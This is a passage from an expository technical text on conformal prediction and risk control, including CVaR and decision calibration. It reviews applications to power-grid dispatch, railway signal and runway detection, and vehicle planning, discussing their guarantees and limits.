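More calibration data narrows this spread, but it does not equalize coverage between calm and stormy hours. That would require conditional coverage, which means that for every input x, the prediction set contains the true outcome with probability at least 1 − α. Building on work by Lei and Wasserman, Vovk proved that no useful method can guarantee this for every distribution. If the input varies continuously, as wind speed and temperature do, any method with this guarantee must return an infinitely long interval with probability at least 1 − α at almost every input.

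Angelopoulos and colleagues give a short version of the argument. They fix an exact combination of weather and demand, x, and any line flow y, however implausible. They then consider a second grid that behaves like the real one, except that with a tiny probability ε an hour has input x and flow y. A calibration set of n hours from the second grid contains no such hour with probability at least 1 − nε, so calibration data from the two grids are nearly indistinguishable. But on the second grid the flow at x is always y, so conditional coverage requires the method to include y there with probability at least 1 − α. On the real grid it must then include y at x with probability at least 1 − α − nε. Since ε can be arbitrarily small and y can be any flow, the method must include every possible flow at x with probability at least 1 − α.

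The intervals are useless even on well-behaved grids, because the method cannot distinguish these from badly behaved ones. An engineer who assumes that flow changes smoothly with the weather can get more useful intervals, but she gives up a guarantee that holds for any distribution.

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, considered the weaker requirement of 1 − α coverage within every group that makes up at least, say, 10% of cases. One can always meet it by raising overall coverage. For example, 99.5% coverage overall guarantees 95% in every such group, because even if all the misses fell in a single tenth of the cases, they would make up at most 5% of that group. They proved that, for continuous inputs, no method can meet the requirement with intervals that are essentially shorter on average than these. With 99 calibration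 hours and α = 0.1, this method uses the largest of the 99 errors as the margin.

This requirement is so hard to meet because "every group" includes arbitrary sets of hours that nobody would think to name. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) lists similar impossibility results for the conditional mean and median, so estimating a typical outcome instead of a range does not avoid the difficulty.

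### Separate thresholds for named groups

An engineer can achieve coverage within a few groups chosen in advance by sorting the calibration cases into those groups and computing a threshold for each group from its own cases. Statisticians call this Mondrian calibration. Vovk showed that the error rate within each group is at most α if the cases are exchangeable.

The categories may depend on the true outcome as well as on the input. Categories based on the true outcome are more useful for a camera that reads railway signals. An engineer can calibrate on red signals alone and guarantee that, when the signal is red, the prediction set contains "red" with probability at least 99.9%. She can accept a lower probability for green signals, where a mistake causes only a delay. Vovk makes the same point about spam filters, which do more harm by discarding a real message than by letting an advertisement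 through.

Every category needs its own minimum number of cases. If one hour in a hundred is stormy, the engineer needs about 9,900 random hours to collect the 99 stormy ones that α = 0.01 requires. If one hour in ten is stormy and she draws 99 independent hours, there is a one-in-three chance that eight or fewer are stormy, which is too few for a finite margin even at α = 0.1. She can deliberately collect extra storm data, as long as the storms in her sample resemble the ones the system will encounter.

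Groups can also overlap, since an hour may be stormy, at night and in winter. Barber and colleagues handle this by computing a threshold for every sufficiently large group that contains the new case and using the largest threshold. How well this works depends on how rich the collection of groups is, as measured by its VC dimension, the largest number of points from which the groups can pick out every possible subset. For example, the set of all balls in a space of d measurements has a VC dimension of d + 1. If the VC dimension is far below the number of calibration cases in the smallest group, the intervals are almost as short as they would be if the engineer knew the true distribution of errors around her model. For very rich collections of groups, the crude solution is again the best available.

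None of these guarantees applies to a particular hour. An operator who asks about tonight's storm gets a guarantee about storms in general, which is usually the most that data can support without further assumptions.

### Equal averages, different catastrophes

Suppose two grids each fall short of demand by an average of 0.1 megawatt-hours per hour. Grid A falls short by 1 megawatt-hour in one hour out of ten. Grid B meets all demand except in one hour out of a million, when it falls short by 100,000 megawatt-hours. Grid B has a 99% chance of getting through a year without any shortfall.

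That perfect year would not be enough data for conformal risk control to choose anything but the most cautious setting. With B = 100,000 and α = 0.1, the method would need 999,999 calibration hours, or 114 years. Even with unlimited data, a limit on the average loss does not distinguish between the two grids.

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, can. At level β, it is the average loss in the worst 1 − β fraction of cases.

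| Average loss per hour (megawatt-hours) | Grid A | Grid B |
|---|---|---|
| All hours | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Worst 10% (β = 0.9) | 1 | 1 |
| Worst 1% (β = 0.99) | 1 | 10 |
| Worst millionth (β = 0.999999) | 1 | 100,000 |

A tail measure at the 90% level still does not distinguish the two grids. Such a measure shows a catastrophe clearly only if its level is about as extreme as the event, and there is little data at such levels.

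A simpler option is to limit how often the loss exceeds a threshold. In *Conformal Risk Control*, Angelopoulos and colleagues did this by counting each case as 1 if its loss is above the threshold and 0 otherwise, then applying the usual rule. This doesn't measure how far the loss exceeds the threshold. They left open whether a conformal method could limit CVaR directly, on average over calibration sets.

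Yeh, Christianson and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Risk Training*, found a way to do it. They start from a formula by Rockafellar and Uryasev, in which CVaR is the minimum over all numbers t of

t + E[max(L − t, 0)] / (1 − β).

The user picks t on separate data, replaces each loss L with t + max(L − t, 0)/(1 − β), and changes B, the upper limit on the loss, in the same way. CVaR is the minimum over t of the new loss's expected value, so that expected value is an upper bound on CVaR for any fixed t. The new loss is monotone if the old one was, so the ordinary rule keeps its expected value, and therefore the CVaR of the next original loss, at or below α.

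This requires more data. For non-negative losses and a constant B, the smallest usable calibration set grows from B/α − 1 to B/(α(1 − β)) − 1 cases. With B = 1, α = 0.1 and β = 0.99, it grows from 9 cases to 999.

Yeh and colleagues tested the method on a simulated grid-scale battery. A neural network forecasts electricity prices for the next 24 hours, and an optimizer plans when to charge and discharge. λ scales the whole plan from 0 (idle) to 1 (full), so a larger λ here means more risk. The average measured CVaR stayed below every target. At the 99% level, for example, it was 3.3 against a target of 5. Protecting against rarer losses lowered the battery's average score, which is profit less penalties for wear and lost flexibility. With a target of 2, the score fell from 8.6 at the 90% level to 1.8 at the 99% level. They raised the score by 7% to 23% on average by including the choice of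 λ in the network's training and then calibrating on fresh data.

At the 90% and 95% levels, the best t was zero or close to it, so controlling the tail amounted to ordinary risk control with a smaller α. With t at zero, the formula reduces to a limit on the average loss, with profits counted as zero. That limit is one-tenth of the CVaR target at the 90% level and one-twentieth at the 95% level.

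The battery guarantee is also weak against extreme events, which a tail guarantee should cover. The method needs an upper limit on the loss, and Yeh and colleagues set it at 100λ because no day in their training and validation data had a higher loss. A price spike larger than any in those data would break the assumption that losses stay within this limit.

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference*, do not assume exchangeability. Their method adjusts λ after every case and keeps the CVaR of the losses so far close to α for any sequence of cases, even one that an adversary chooses. The bound on the excess over α shrinks as 1/√T after T cases, whereas comparable methods for average loss achieve 1/T. The constants in the bound also grow quickly as the CVaR level rises. For losses between 0 and 1,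 the bound falls to 0.1 after about 100,000 cases at the 90% level, but only after more than 600 million at the 99% level. The excess on real sequences is probably smaller than this worst-case bound.

### A vehicle planner that limits tail risk

*Distribution-Free Risk-Aware Planning and Control Under Uncertainty Using Conformal Spectral Risk Control* (Eom and Ersal, 2026) extends the idea to spectral risk measures. These are weighted averages of the possible losses in which worse losses never get less weight than milder ones. CVaR is the special case with no weight below level β and equal weight above it. The Wang measure is another example, with weights that increase gradually.

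Their method ranks each calibration loss within the overall distribution of losses, gives it the weight for that rank, and applies a weighted version of the conformal rule. The proof assumes that this distribution is known, so it does not cover the error from estimating it. They estimate it from a separate set of cases and check by simulation that the risk stays under the limit. In one scenario, estimating from 1,000 cases worked no better than estimating from 100, which is reassuring for that scenario.

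The planner uses these results in a form of model predictive control. Every tenth of a second, it plans the next second of driving and carries out the first step. Calibration gives a safety radius around an obstacle's predicted position at each future step. With CVaR at the 90% level and a limit of zero, the radius must be at least the average prediction error in the worst tenth of cases.

In the main experiment, Eom and Ersal simulated an obstacle moving straight towards the vehicle and gave the trajectory predictor an artificial error of half a metre in each direction. They used 1,000 trajectories for calibration, 100 to estimate the loss distribution and 1,000 for testing. The comparison planner used the same CVaR level but estimated the risk from 100 samples from the biased predictor.

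| Result over 1,000 simulated runs | Comparison planner | Conformal planner |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that violated the risk limit | 52.9% | 6.0% |
| Runs that avoided the obstacle | 67.5% | 100% |
| Average planning time (milliseconds) | 104.9 | 49.9 |

The comparison planner never saw the true positions that revealed the bias, so much of the improvement may come from calibrating on real outcomes rather than from the tail measure. A comparison with a planner calibrated to limit the average error would have shown how much the tail measure added.

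The 6% violation rate is an example of the averaging problem. Eom and Ersal's guarantee holds only on average over all obstacle trajectories, but they checked the risk limit separately for each trajectory, using 10,000 random samples each time. None of the violations led to a collision.

A thousand runs without a collision provide only modest evidence about rare collisions. The formula for a clean record gives 90% confidence that the planner collides in fewer than 0.23% of such encounters, or about one in 435.

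## How is calibration used in power-grid dispatch?

Operators base a dispatch on imperfect forecasts of demand, wind and sunshine. They can use past forecast errors to make the dispatch safer in two ways. In forecast calibration, the operator builds a prediction set for the uncertain quantities, such as the output of each wind farm, and chooses the cheapest dispatch that stays within every limit for every outcome in the set. This is called robust optimization. In decision calibration, the operator plans a dispatch for each past case, checks whether the actual outcome would have broken a limit, and adjusts the size of the set until violations are rare enough.

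Forecast calibration keeps the guarantee of conformal prediction, but it often makes dispatch safer than the operator required. Dispatch costs less with decision calibration, which in general has no formal guarantee.

### Coverage is sufficient for safety but not necessary

If the prediction set contains the true outcome, the dispatch respects all limits, because the optimizer required this for every outcome in the set. A violation can therefore occur only when the set misses:

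P(violation) ≤ P(miss) ≤ α.

A dispatch can be safe even when the outcome falls outside the predicted interval. In the earlier example, a line with a limit of 500 megawatts had a forecast of 460 and an interval that ended at 484. A flow of 490 megawatts would be outside the interval but within the line's limit. A wind farm may likewise miss its forecast by a wide margin without overloading any lines, because the lines in that part of the grid are half empty. Both cases count as coverage failures. A set with 90% coverage may therefore lead to dispatches that are safe 99% of the time, in which case the operator pays for more reserve capacity than a 90% safety target would require.

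The shape of the set also affects the cost. If each wind farm has its own interval, the plan must allow for every farm falling short by its maximum at once, which may never happen. *Enhancing Electricity-System Resilience with Adaptive Robust Optimization and Conformal Uncertainty Characterization* (2025) addresses a similar problem in planning for power outages. It combines a conformal interval for each region with one for the system-wide total, which rules out the worst outcome in all regions at once. However, each added interval raises the chance that at least one will miss the true value.

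### Safety margins for transmission lines

*Conformal Margins for Electrical Transmission Capacity Under Fixed Balancing Policies* (Balaraman, Srinivasan and Sundar, 2026) uses forecast calibration to prevent overloaded lines. The operator keeps its usual dispatch program, which treats the forecast as exact. A second program then makes the smallest change to the dispatch that leaves enough spare capacity on every line.

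The spare capacity has to allow for forecast errors and for the grid's response to them. When a wind farm produces less than forecast, automatic generation control raises the output of other plants to make up the shortfall. In this study, each plant covers a fixed share of the shortfall. This restores the balance between supply and demand, but it does not account for line limits, so it can overload a line.

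Margins calibrated on past deviations would be of little use if changing the dispatch also changed the deviations. Balaraman and colleagues prove that it does not, under certain conditions. Let ωᵢ be the forecast error at node i of the grid, Ω the sum of the errors at all nodes, and aᵢ the share of the total that plants at node i cover. After balancing, the power fed in at node i differs from the plan by

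rᵢ = ωᵢ − aᵢΩ.

The planned dispatch does not appear in this formula. If the dispatch does not affect the forecast errors and the shares stay fixed, these deviations have the same distribution under every dispatch, a property called set-point invariance. In a linear power-flow model, the flow on a line is a weighted sum of the power fed in at the nodes, so the deviations in line flow do not depend on the dispatch either.

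For example, suppose plants A and B each cover half of any shortfall. On one line, each extra megawatt from A adds 0.6 megawatts of flow, each from B adds 0.2, and each from a wind farm adds 0.1. If the wind farm produces 20 megawatts less than forecast, A and B each produce 10 more, and the flow rises by 6 + 2 − 2 = 6 megawatts. An operator who moves 50 megawatts of production from A to B beforehand lowers the planned flow by 20 megawatts, but the wind shortfall still adds 6.

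The invariance can fail if a plant reaches its maximum or minimum output and cannot deliver its share (saturation). It can also fail if the shares or the set of running plants change, or if the forecast errors depend on the schedule. The errors probably depend on the schedule when a wind farm is ordered to produce less than it could, since it can often meet the reduced schedule even when the wind is weaker than forecast. In a more accurate, nonlinear model of alternating current, the effect of a forecast error on a line can also depend on the dispatch.

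To prevent saturation, Balaraman and colleagues also calibrate an interval for the total error and reserve enough plant capacity to cover it.

#### One line at a time or all lines together

Balaraman and colleagues compute two kinds of margin. A per-line margin uses only that line's past deviations, and each direction of flow has its own margin. For 90% coverage, each direction may miss 5% of the time. A joint margin is meant to hold on all lines at once. To score each case, they divide each line's deviation by its typical size in the training data and take the largest result. They again score the two directions separately.

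Both were tested on RTS-GMLC, a standard test grid with 73 nodes and 120 lines. The data covered one hour with high solar output from each day in July, with 12 actual outcomes for each hour. These were split chronologically into 120 training cases, 120 calibration cases and 132 test cases.

| Target coverage | Joint margins, all lines at once | Per-line margins, average line | Per-line margins, all lines at once |
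|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 87.1% | 85.7% | 5.3% |
| 95% | 95.5% | 89.9% | 6.8% |

Per-line margins provide very little information about the grid as a whole. If 120 lines each had 90% coverage and varied independently, all of them would stay within their margins about three times in a million. The measured figure is higher, at 5.3%, because one forecast error affects many lines at once.

An engineer could try to cover the whole grid by making the per-line margins stricter. Keeping the total allowance at 10% would give each of the 240 combinations of line and direction an allowance of 1/2,400, which requires at least 2,399 calibration cases. Joint margins need only 19, but they are much wider and use up a large part of the capacity on some lines. If the margins for the two directions add up to more than twice the line's limit, no planned flow satisfies both and the re-dispatch has no solution.

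#### What the re-dispatch achieved

For this reason, Balaraman and colleagues used the 90% per-line margins for re-dispatch, with 95% coverage for the total error. Under the original dispatch, the worst overload was about 15% above a line's limit. After re-dispatch, all lines stayed within their limits in 131 of the 132 test cases, and the one remaining overload was below 0.3%. Operating costs rose by 1.46% on average and by 7.79% at most. The program minimizes the squared changes in plant output, so a version that minimized cost instead might raise costs less.

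In 125 of the 132 cases, at least one line deviated by more than its margin, but only one of these deviations caused an overload. Most lines had capacity to spare. The formal guarantee is far weaker than this result. It ensures, for any given line, at least an 85% chance that the line stays within its limit and no plant saturates. On a more heavily loaded grid, the same guarantee could hold even with many more overloads.

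The 132 test cases also provide less evidence than their number suggests, because they come from only 11 days. The calibration cases come from only 10. Outcomes from the same hour probably resemble each other, which may partly explain why the 95% per-line margins covered only 89.9%. Balaraman and colleagues assume exchangeability and do not study changes over time. Their line limits apply to the intact grid, so the results do not show that the dispatch meets the N-1 criterion.

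### Calibrating the violations themselves

Decision calibration is meant to avoid unnecessary coverage. The loss is 1 if the dispatch breaks a limit and 0 otherwise, and the control parameter is the size of the prediction set. The standard guarantee of conformal risk control requires that a larger set never increase the loss, but here a larger set can cause a violation that a smaller set would have avoided.

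Suppose a line with a limit of 100 megawatts carries power from south to north. A wind farm and an expensive plant are in the south, and a cheap plant in the north balances all the wind errors. If the set allows for errors of up to 20 megawatts either way, the northern plant keeps 20 megawatts of capacity in reserve, and the line carries 55 megawatts. If the set allows for 30, the northern plant keeps 30 in reserve, the southern plant produces 10 more, and the line carries 65. Each plan is safe for every error in its set.

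Now the wind farm produces 40 megawatts more than forecast, which is outside both sets. The northern plant reduces its output by 40 megawatts, so the flow northwards rises by the same amount. The line then carries 95 megawatts under the plan with the smaller set and 105 under the plan with the larger one.

A larger set changes the optimizer's plan, and the new plan is safe only for outcomes inside that set. The loss is therefore not monotone in the size of the set, so the bound of conformal risk control does not apply.

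#### Decision-calibrated sets

In *Decision-calibrated prediction sets for robust power system operations*, Stratigakos, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested how well decision calibration works without that guarantee. Their task is to schedule power and reserves 15 minutes ahead. A neural network forecasts the output of several wind farms and estimates how large the errors will be and how they move together. These estimates determine the shape of the prediction set, and a threshold ρ sets its size. The researchers tried a diamond, an ellipsoid, a box, and a polyhedron that combines the diamond and the box.

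An optimizer then chooses the dispatch, the reserves and each plant's share of the balancing so that the plan works for every outcome in the set. Stratigakos and colleagues set ρ as follows.

1. Find the ρ that ordinary conformal prediction would choose. This is the largest size they consider, because coverage is already sufficient for safety.
2. Try a ρ halfway between zero and that value. For each calibration case whose outcome lies outside the set, run the optimizer and check whether the outcome would have broken a limit. Cases inside the set are safe by design.
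3. If a case had a violation at a larger size already tried, count it as a violation at this size too.
4. If the violation rate, with the usual allowance for the unseen case, meets the target, try a smaller size. Otherwise try a larger one. Keep halving the range until it is narrow.

Step 3 applies the worst-value remedy for non-monotone losses only to the few sizes the search tries, so it can miss a violation at a size in between. Checking every size on a list fixed in advance would restore the guarantee, provided the largest size were safe, but would require many more optimizer runs.

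Stratigakos and colleagues used 1,500 calibration cases and 4,500 test cases on a 5-node grid with 2 wind farms and on RTS-GMLC with 4 wind farms. They set targets of 70% to 95% for the share of cases without a violation. All figures in the table except the costs are averages over all targets and set shapes.

| Result | 5-node grid | RTS-GMLC |
|---|---|---|
| Safety above target, coverage-based sets (percentage points) | 11.5 | 13.5 |
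| Safety above target, decision-calibrated sets (percentage points) | 3.2 | 3.1 |
| Coverage below target, decision-calibrated sets (percentage points) | 16.3 | 23.0 |
| Size threshold ρ, coverage-based relative to decision-calibrated | 1.76 times | 1.92 times |
| Extra cost of coverage-based sets per 15 minutes | $0.93 to $1.89 | $2,880 to $4,960 |

The cost comparison at each target is between the cheapest coverage-based set and the cheapest decision-calibrated set. Each cost is the value of the optimizer's objective, which on RTS-GMLC also includes heavy penalties for discarding wind power and for limits that the plan cannot meet. Some of the saving may therefore come from lower penalties rather than lower spending on fuel or reserves.

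On the RTS-GMLC test system, the ellipsoid was the cheapest shape but fell short of the 85%, 90% and 95% targets by about 1.8 percentage points on average. The polyhedron met every target and cost $209 to $856 more per 15 minutes. A 95% target still allows a violation in one 15-minute period out of twenty, or about five a day.

The wind may have been easier to forecast in the test period than in the calibration period, which would explain the excess of about three points. Stratigakos and colleagues consider the excess consistent with the caution built into conformal risk control, but this is less likely because, with 1,500 calibration cases, the allowance for the unseen case is less than 0.1 points. The coverage-based sets also exceeded their targets, by 2.0 points on the small grid and 4.2 on RTS-GMLC, although theory predicts almost no excess. In a period when wind is harder to forecast,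 the same method could fall short of its target. Stratigakos and colleagues treat the errors as approximately exchangeable and recommend regular recalibration.

#### Estimating the risk of a fixed set

Another approach, in *Calibrating Decision Robustness via Inverse Conformal Risk Control* (Zhou and Zhu, 2025), fixes the size of the set first, without using the data, so the losses need not be monotone. It then estimates the risk at that size with the same average as conformal risk control, which counts the unseen case as the largest possible loss. On average over calibration sets, this estimate is at least as high as the true risk.

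This guarantee is modest, since the plain average of the losses is already correct on average. If the cases are independent, Zhou and Zhu also give a high-probability guarantee by adding a further term. For a 0-or-1 loss with 1,500 cases and δ = 0.1, that term is about 3.4 percentage points.

Zhou and Zhu calculate the estimate for two losses at every size: the rate of misses, and regret, which is the extra cost compared with the best decision in hindsight. An operator can then see how much each increase in size costs and choose a compromise. The estimates for the chosen size may be too optimistic because the same data was used to choose it, so they set aside part of the data and recompute the estimates on it after the choice. The same check would work for a size found by the search of Stratigakos and colleagues, with the violation rate as the loss.

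### Learned models that shape the dispatch

None of these grid experiments tests a learned controller. Balaraman and colleagues use forecasts supplied with the test grid, and an optimizer chooses the dispatch. Stratigakos and colleagues train a neural network, but only to forecast wind power, and an optimizer again makes the decision. The same is true of Yeh and colleagues' simulated battery.

A learned model can have more influence if it replaces part of the optimization problem, for example by estimating whether a dispatch would overload a line. This is risky, as *Conformal Mixed-Integer Constraint Learning with Feasibility Guarantees* (Ovalle, Biegler and colleagues, 2025) explains, because an optimizer looks for extreme solutions, and some decisions look cheap and safe only because the model is wrong about them. The model's errors therefore tend to be worse for the chosen decisions than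 for a random sample of past cases. Under the assumptions of Balaraman and colleagues, forecast errors do not have this problem because the dispatch cannot affect them.

Ovalle and colleagues put a conformal interval around the model's estimate and require the whole interval to lie within the limits. The resulting decision satisfies the true constraint with probability at least 1 − α, provided that, among truly safe decisions, passing this check is independent of whether the interval contains the true value. This assumption may not hold for an upper limit on line flow, since an interval that is too low passes more easily and is more likely to miss the true value. Their case studies reached the target rates, but the method is general, and the assumption would need testing on a grid.

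#### Bounds on the cost of a learned dispatch

Some neural networks, called optimization proxies, replace the optimizer and output a dispatch in a fraction of the time. *Tightening Optimality Gap with Confidence Through Conformal Prediction* (Li, Klamkin and colleagues, 2025) uses two of them to estimate the lowest possible cost. One outputs a dispatch that satisfies all the constraints, so its cost cannot be below the minimum. The other calculates a lower bound on the cost. The minimum always lies between the two values, but the interval can be too wide to be useful.

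In one study of power-grid dispatch, conformal prediction narrowed a range of costs to an interval with a target coverage of 90%. On a grid with 1,354 nodes, the average width fell from 3.9% of the minimum cost to 1.0%. On two smaller grids, with 89 and 118 nodes, it fell from 0.41% to 0.19% and from 0.28% to 0.10%, respectively. Measured coverage was between 89.7% and 90.3%.

A simpler version of the method did badly where the proxies were most accurate. It moved the ends of the interval by fixed amounts, which could eliminate an interval that was already narrow. Coverage was only about 50% among the 5% of cases with the narrowest original intervals. Li and colleagues corrected this by setting a minimum width and keeping any original interval narrower than that minimum.

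The simpler version also uses the calibration data to choose the narrowest of four types of interval. This weakens its formal guarantee by about four percentage points when there are 1,000 calibration cases.

These intervals could help an operator decide whether to accept a proxy's dispatch or spend more time looking for a cheaper one. They don't measure line safety, which depends on the constraints the dispatch already satisfies.

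*Self-Certifying Primal-Dual Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Batch Economic Dispatch* (2025) makes the same decision without calibration data or an assumption of exchangeability. It accepts the proxy's dispatch if the gap between the two original bounds is within a chosen tolerance, and otherwise runs a conventional solver. The cost therefore never exceeds the minimum by more than that tolerance. The method saves time only if the original bounds are usually tight.

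#### A learned selector against a fixed list

The N-1 criterion makes dispatch problems very large. Even with linear power flow, the problem for a grid with 2,000 nodes has about 23 million constraints. Only a few are binding, meaning that they restrict the cheapest dispatch. Several research groups have trained neural networks to predict the binding constraints in each case, so that the optimizer can ignore the rest.

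*When Does Learned Constraint Selection Pay in Security-Constrained Optimisation?* (Kazemi and Kazemtabrizi, 2026) compared such a network with the simple rule of always enforcing every constraint that was binding in any training case. On a grid with 118 nodes, the rule enforced only nine constraints. Enforcing extra constraints does no harm, because a constraint that is not binding leaves the cheapest dispatch unchanged.

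Across 3,000 test cases, the network's selection led to a violation in 4.1%, while the fixed list led to none. Both methods were roughly 240 times faster than solving the full problem. On a grid with 500 nodes, both were about 80,000 times faster, but the network's selection still led to violations in 4.6% of cases. A repair step removed the violations by adding the missing constraints and solving the problem again. Another network predicted the dispatch directly, with no repair step, and its predictions violated at least one constraint in every test case.

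The fixed list is less reliable when the grid itself changes, for example when a line is out for maintenance. Kazemi and Kazemtabrizi used conformal risk control to choose the list's length. They ranked the constraints by how often they were binding in one group of grid configurations and calibrated the length on another group. The loss is 1 if a new configuration has a binding constraint missing from the list. A longer list can never increase this loss, so the loss is monotone and the full guarantee applies.

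On the 118-node grid, the method could not certify a risk of 5% for any list. Even a list of all the constraints seen in the first group missed a binding constraint in 16.9% of new configurations. On the 2,000-node grid, a list of eight constraints met the 5% level in all 500 random splits of the data, with no misses. With about 40 calibration configurations, the method cannot certify a risk below about 2.4%.

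Keeping the two groups separate proved important. When Kazemi and Kazemtabrizi used the calibration configurations to rank the constraints, the miss rate was 16.4%, against a target of 5%. The guarantee also assumes that configurations are exchangeable, which is doubtful when operators plan maintenance by season. It applies only to the fixed list, not to the neural network.

The same study includes one clear test of a learned controller, in unit commitment, where the operator decides which plants to switch on for each hour of the next day. A fixed list is expensive here because an unnecessary plant costs money even when idle. A neural network's schedules alone were unworkable on 95% of test days for the 118-node grid and on all 30 for the 500-node grid. After a repair step switched on more plants where needed, the schedules worked on every test day. They cost 2.9% and 0.2% more, respectively,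 than a conventional solver's schedules, which were themselves optimal only to within 5%. Kazemi and Kazemtabrizi did not calibrate this controller, so its record on 73 test days is the only statistical evidence for it.

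## How is calibration used on railways, in aviation and on roads?

In transport, engineers mostly calibrate the detection of objects in camera images and predictions of what other people will do next. A system may need to detect a trackside signal, a runway ahead or a car in fog, or predict where a pedestrian will be in two seconds. Researchers have tested calibrated versions of such systems on recorded images and in simulators. The value of each guarantee depends largely on what counts as one case, which may be an image, a detected object, a flight or a whole street scene.

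### Railway signals

On high-speed lines, drivers see their signals on a display in the cab. Equipping every secondary line this way would cost too much, so drivers there still read lights beside the track. Andéol, Fel and colleagues (2023) tested how well neural networks can locate these lights in video filmed from the cab, in *Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control*. These networks, called object detectors, draw a box around each signal they find. A later stage would read the colour inside the box, so the box should contain the whole signal. Calibration adds a margin to every side of the box.

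The researchers took 3,414 images from videos of 41 French railway lines and marked 3,508 signals by hand. To pick the images, they ran an existing detector with a low confidence threshold and left at least five seconds between detections, so that the same signal would rarely appear twice. This saved labour, but the images probably under-represent signals too faint for that detector, which makes the task look easier than it is.

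They calculated the margin at α = 0.1 for three ways of measuring the loss on an image. The table shows the average factor by which the sides of the boxes had to grow when every box was given the same margin in pixels.

| Loss on one image | DiffusionDet, off the shelf | DETR, trained on railway images | YOLOv5m, trained on railway images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if the boxes fully cover fewer than 75% of the signals, otherwise 0 | 9.83 | 7.74 | 25.96 |
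| Fraction of signals not fully covered | 3.22 | 3.36 | 13.06 |
| Average fraction of each signal's area left uncovered | 1.56 | 2.16 | 12.25 |

If a box 40 pixels wide grew by a factor of 9.83, it would span 393 pixels, almost a third of the image's width, and would hardly help the next stage find the signal. With the area-based loss, the same box would grow to only 62 pixels, because that loss tolerates a signal that sticks out of the box a little.

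Missed signals cause part of the growth in the margins under the stricter losses. A signal counts as covered if any box contains it. If the detector finds one signal and misses another in the same image, a large enough margin can stretch the box around the first until it also contains the second. This lowers the loss but does not help anyone read the missed signal.

The measured losses were close to 10% for DiffusionDet and YOLOv5m. For DETR they were 12% to 13%, which is further from 10% than chance usually produces with 1,000 images for calibration and 1,000 for testing.

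#### When no margin is large enough

Before the extra training on railway images, no margin worked for DETR or YOLOv5m. The detectors output only boxes with a confidence score of at least 0.3. If a detector outputs no boxes for an image that contains a signal, there is nothing to enlarge, and the loss is 1 at every margin. With 1,914 calibration images and α = 0.1, the losses may total at most 190.5, so 191 such images rule out every margin. These detectors therefore lacked the safe fallback setting that conformal risk control needs.

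An engineer could create such a setting by assuming that any image without a detection might have a signal anywhere in it. But long stretches of railway have no signal in view, and the train would have to slow down on all of them.

Images without signals also lower the average loss, because they count as zero loss. If half of the images contain no signal, an average loss of 10% allows an average loss of 20% on the images that contain one. A railway concerned about missed signals could calibrate only on images that contain signals, just as an engineer can set a separate threshold for red signals.

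Andéol and colleagues also calibrated box by box, which gives a guarantee that covers only the signals the detector found. By this measure, YOLOv5m looked best among the off-the-shelf detectors. Its boxes had to be enlarged by a factor of only 1.35, against 1.53 for DiffusionDet, because it reported few boxes and they were accurate. Yet it was one of the two detectors for which no image-level margin existed.

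Calibration does help with the signals a detector has found. *Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Detection of Railway Signals* (Andéol, Fel and colleagues, 2023) reports a smaller experiment with 1,395 images from 25 railway lines. Before calibration, DiffusionDet's boxes fully contained 10.6% of the signals it had detected. After calibration, they contained 89% to 92%, against a target of 90%.

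The image-level guarantee treats single images from recorded video as exchangeable. But a signal appears in many images as a train approaches, and safety depends on the system finding it in time for the train to brake. Images from the same line also resemble each other, so the margins might not hold on a line outside the data. A guarantee for new lines would have to treat each whole line as the exchangeable unit, and with 41 lines, α could not be set below 1/42, or about 2.4%. The researchers doubt that conformal prediction alone can reach sufficiently low risk levels.

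#### Calibrating the detection threshold

Lowering a detector's confidence threshold makes it report more boxes, so it misses fewer signals. In *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control*, Andéol, Mossina and colleagues (2025) calibrate this threshold first. One of their losses is the shortfall in boxes. If an image has four objects and the detector reports three boxes, the loss is 0.25. They then calibrate the margin around each box and a set of possible classes for each object.

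Using the same images to set the threshold and then the margin needs care, because the margin depends on a threshold that already depends on those images. The method therefore computes two thresholds. The system in use applies the lower one, which allows for a loss of 1 on the unseen image. The margin is calculated with a slightly higher one, computed as if the unseen image had no loss. Fewer boxes pass the higher threshold, so the margin is, if anything, too large. The risk level for the margin must also exceed the level for the threshold by at least 1/(n + 1).

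The argument assumes that extra boxes never increase the loss. This assumption can fail because the software may pair a real object with a different box when more boxes are available. The worst-value replacement for non-monotone losses fixes this problem.

They tested the method on 5,000 everyday photographs, not railway images, and used half of them for calibration. The total risk level for position and class was 0.1. DETR kept 19 boxes per photograph with the shortfall loss and 26 with a stricter loss that counts any shortfall as 1. In the best of a large number of runs, the boxes had to grow to only 1.06 times their original size, but in many others they grew as large as the photograph.

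The method doesn't limit false alarms. The share of reported boxes that are false alarms can rise or fall as the threshold moves, and replacing that share with its worst value generally leaves no threshold that passes. On a railway, a false alarm could cause a train to stop unnecessarily.

Uncertain predictions are less of a problem in maintenance. *CVCM Track Circuits Pre-emptive Failure Diagnostics for Predictive Maintenance* (2025) describes a neural network that diagnoses faults in track circuits, the electrical circuits that show whether a train is on a section of track. It outputs a set of likely failure types that is meant to include the true type 99% of the time. Even a set with two types narrows down the cause of the fault.

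### Runways

Airliners can already land using radio beacons and satellite navigation, and aircraft makers are studying cameras as an addition or a replacement. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) calibrates a detector for such a system. The detector draws a box around the runway. The software then crops the image to that box, locates the runway's corners and calculates the aircraft's position from them. The position becomes unreliable if the box cuts off so much of the runway that fewer than three corners remain visible, but a box that is too large makes the corners harder to locate precisely.

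The conformal experiments used part of a set of 2,315 real and synthetic images, each with one runway. The two detectors had been trained on synthetic images. Measured coverage was between 73.9% and 77.1%, against a target of 70%, and the sides of the boxes grew by only 11% to 16% on average.

Coverage exceeded the target because each side of a box had its own margin and a quarter of the risk allowance. This split is exact only if no box misses on two sides at once. The 2023 railway study had found it better to score each box by the largest of its four errors and compute a single margin. For DiffusionDet with additive margins, this reduced coverage from 96% to 92%, closer to the 90% target, and the boxes grew by a factor of 1.53 instead of 1.88.

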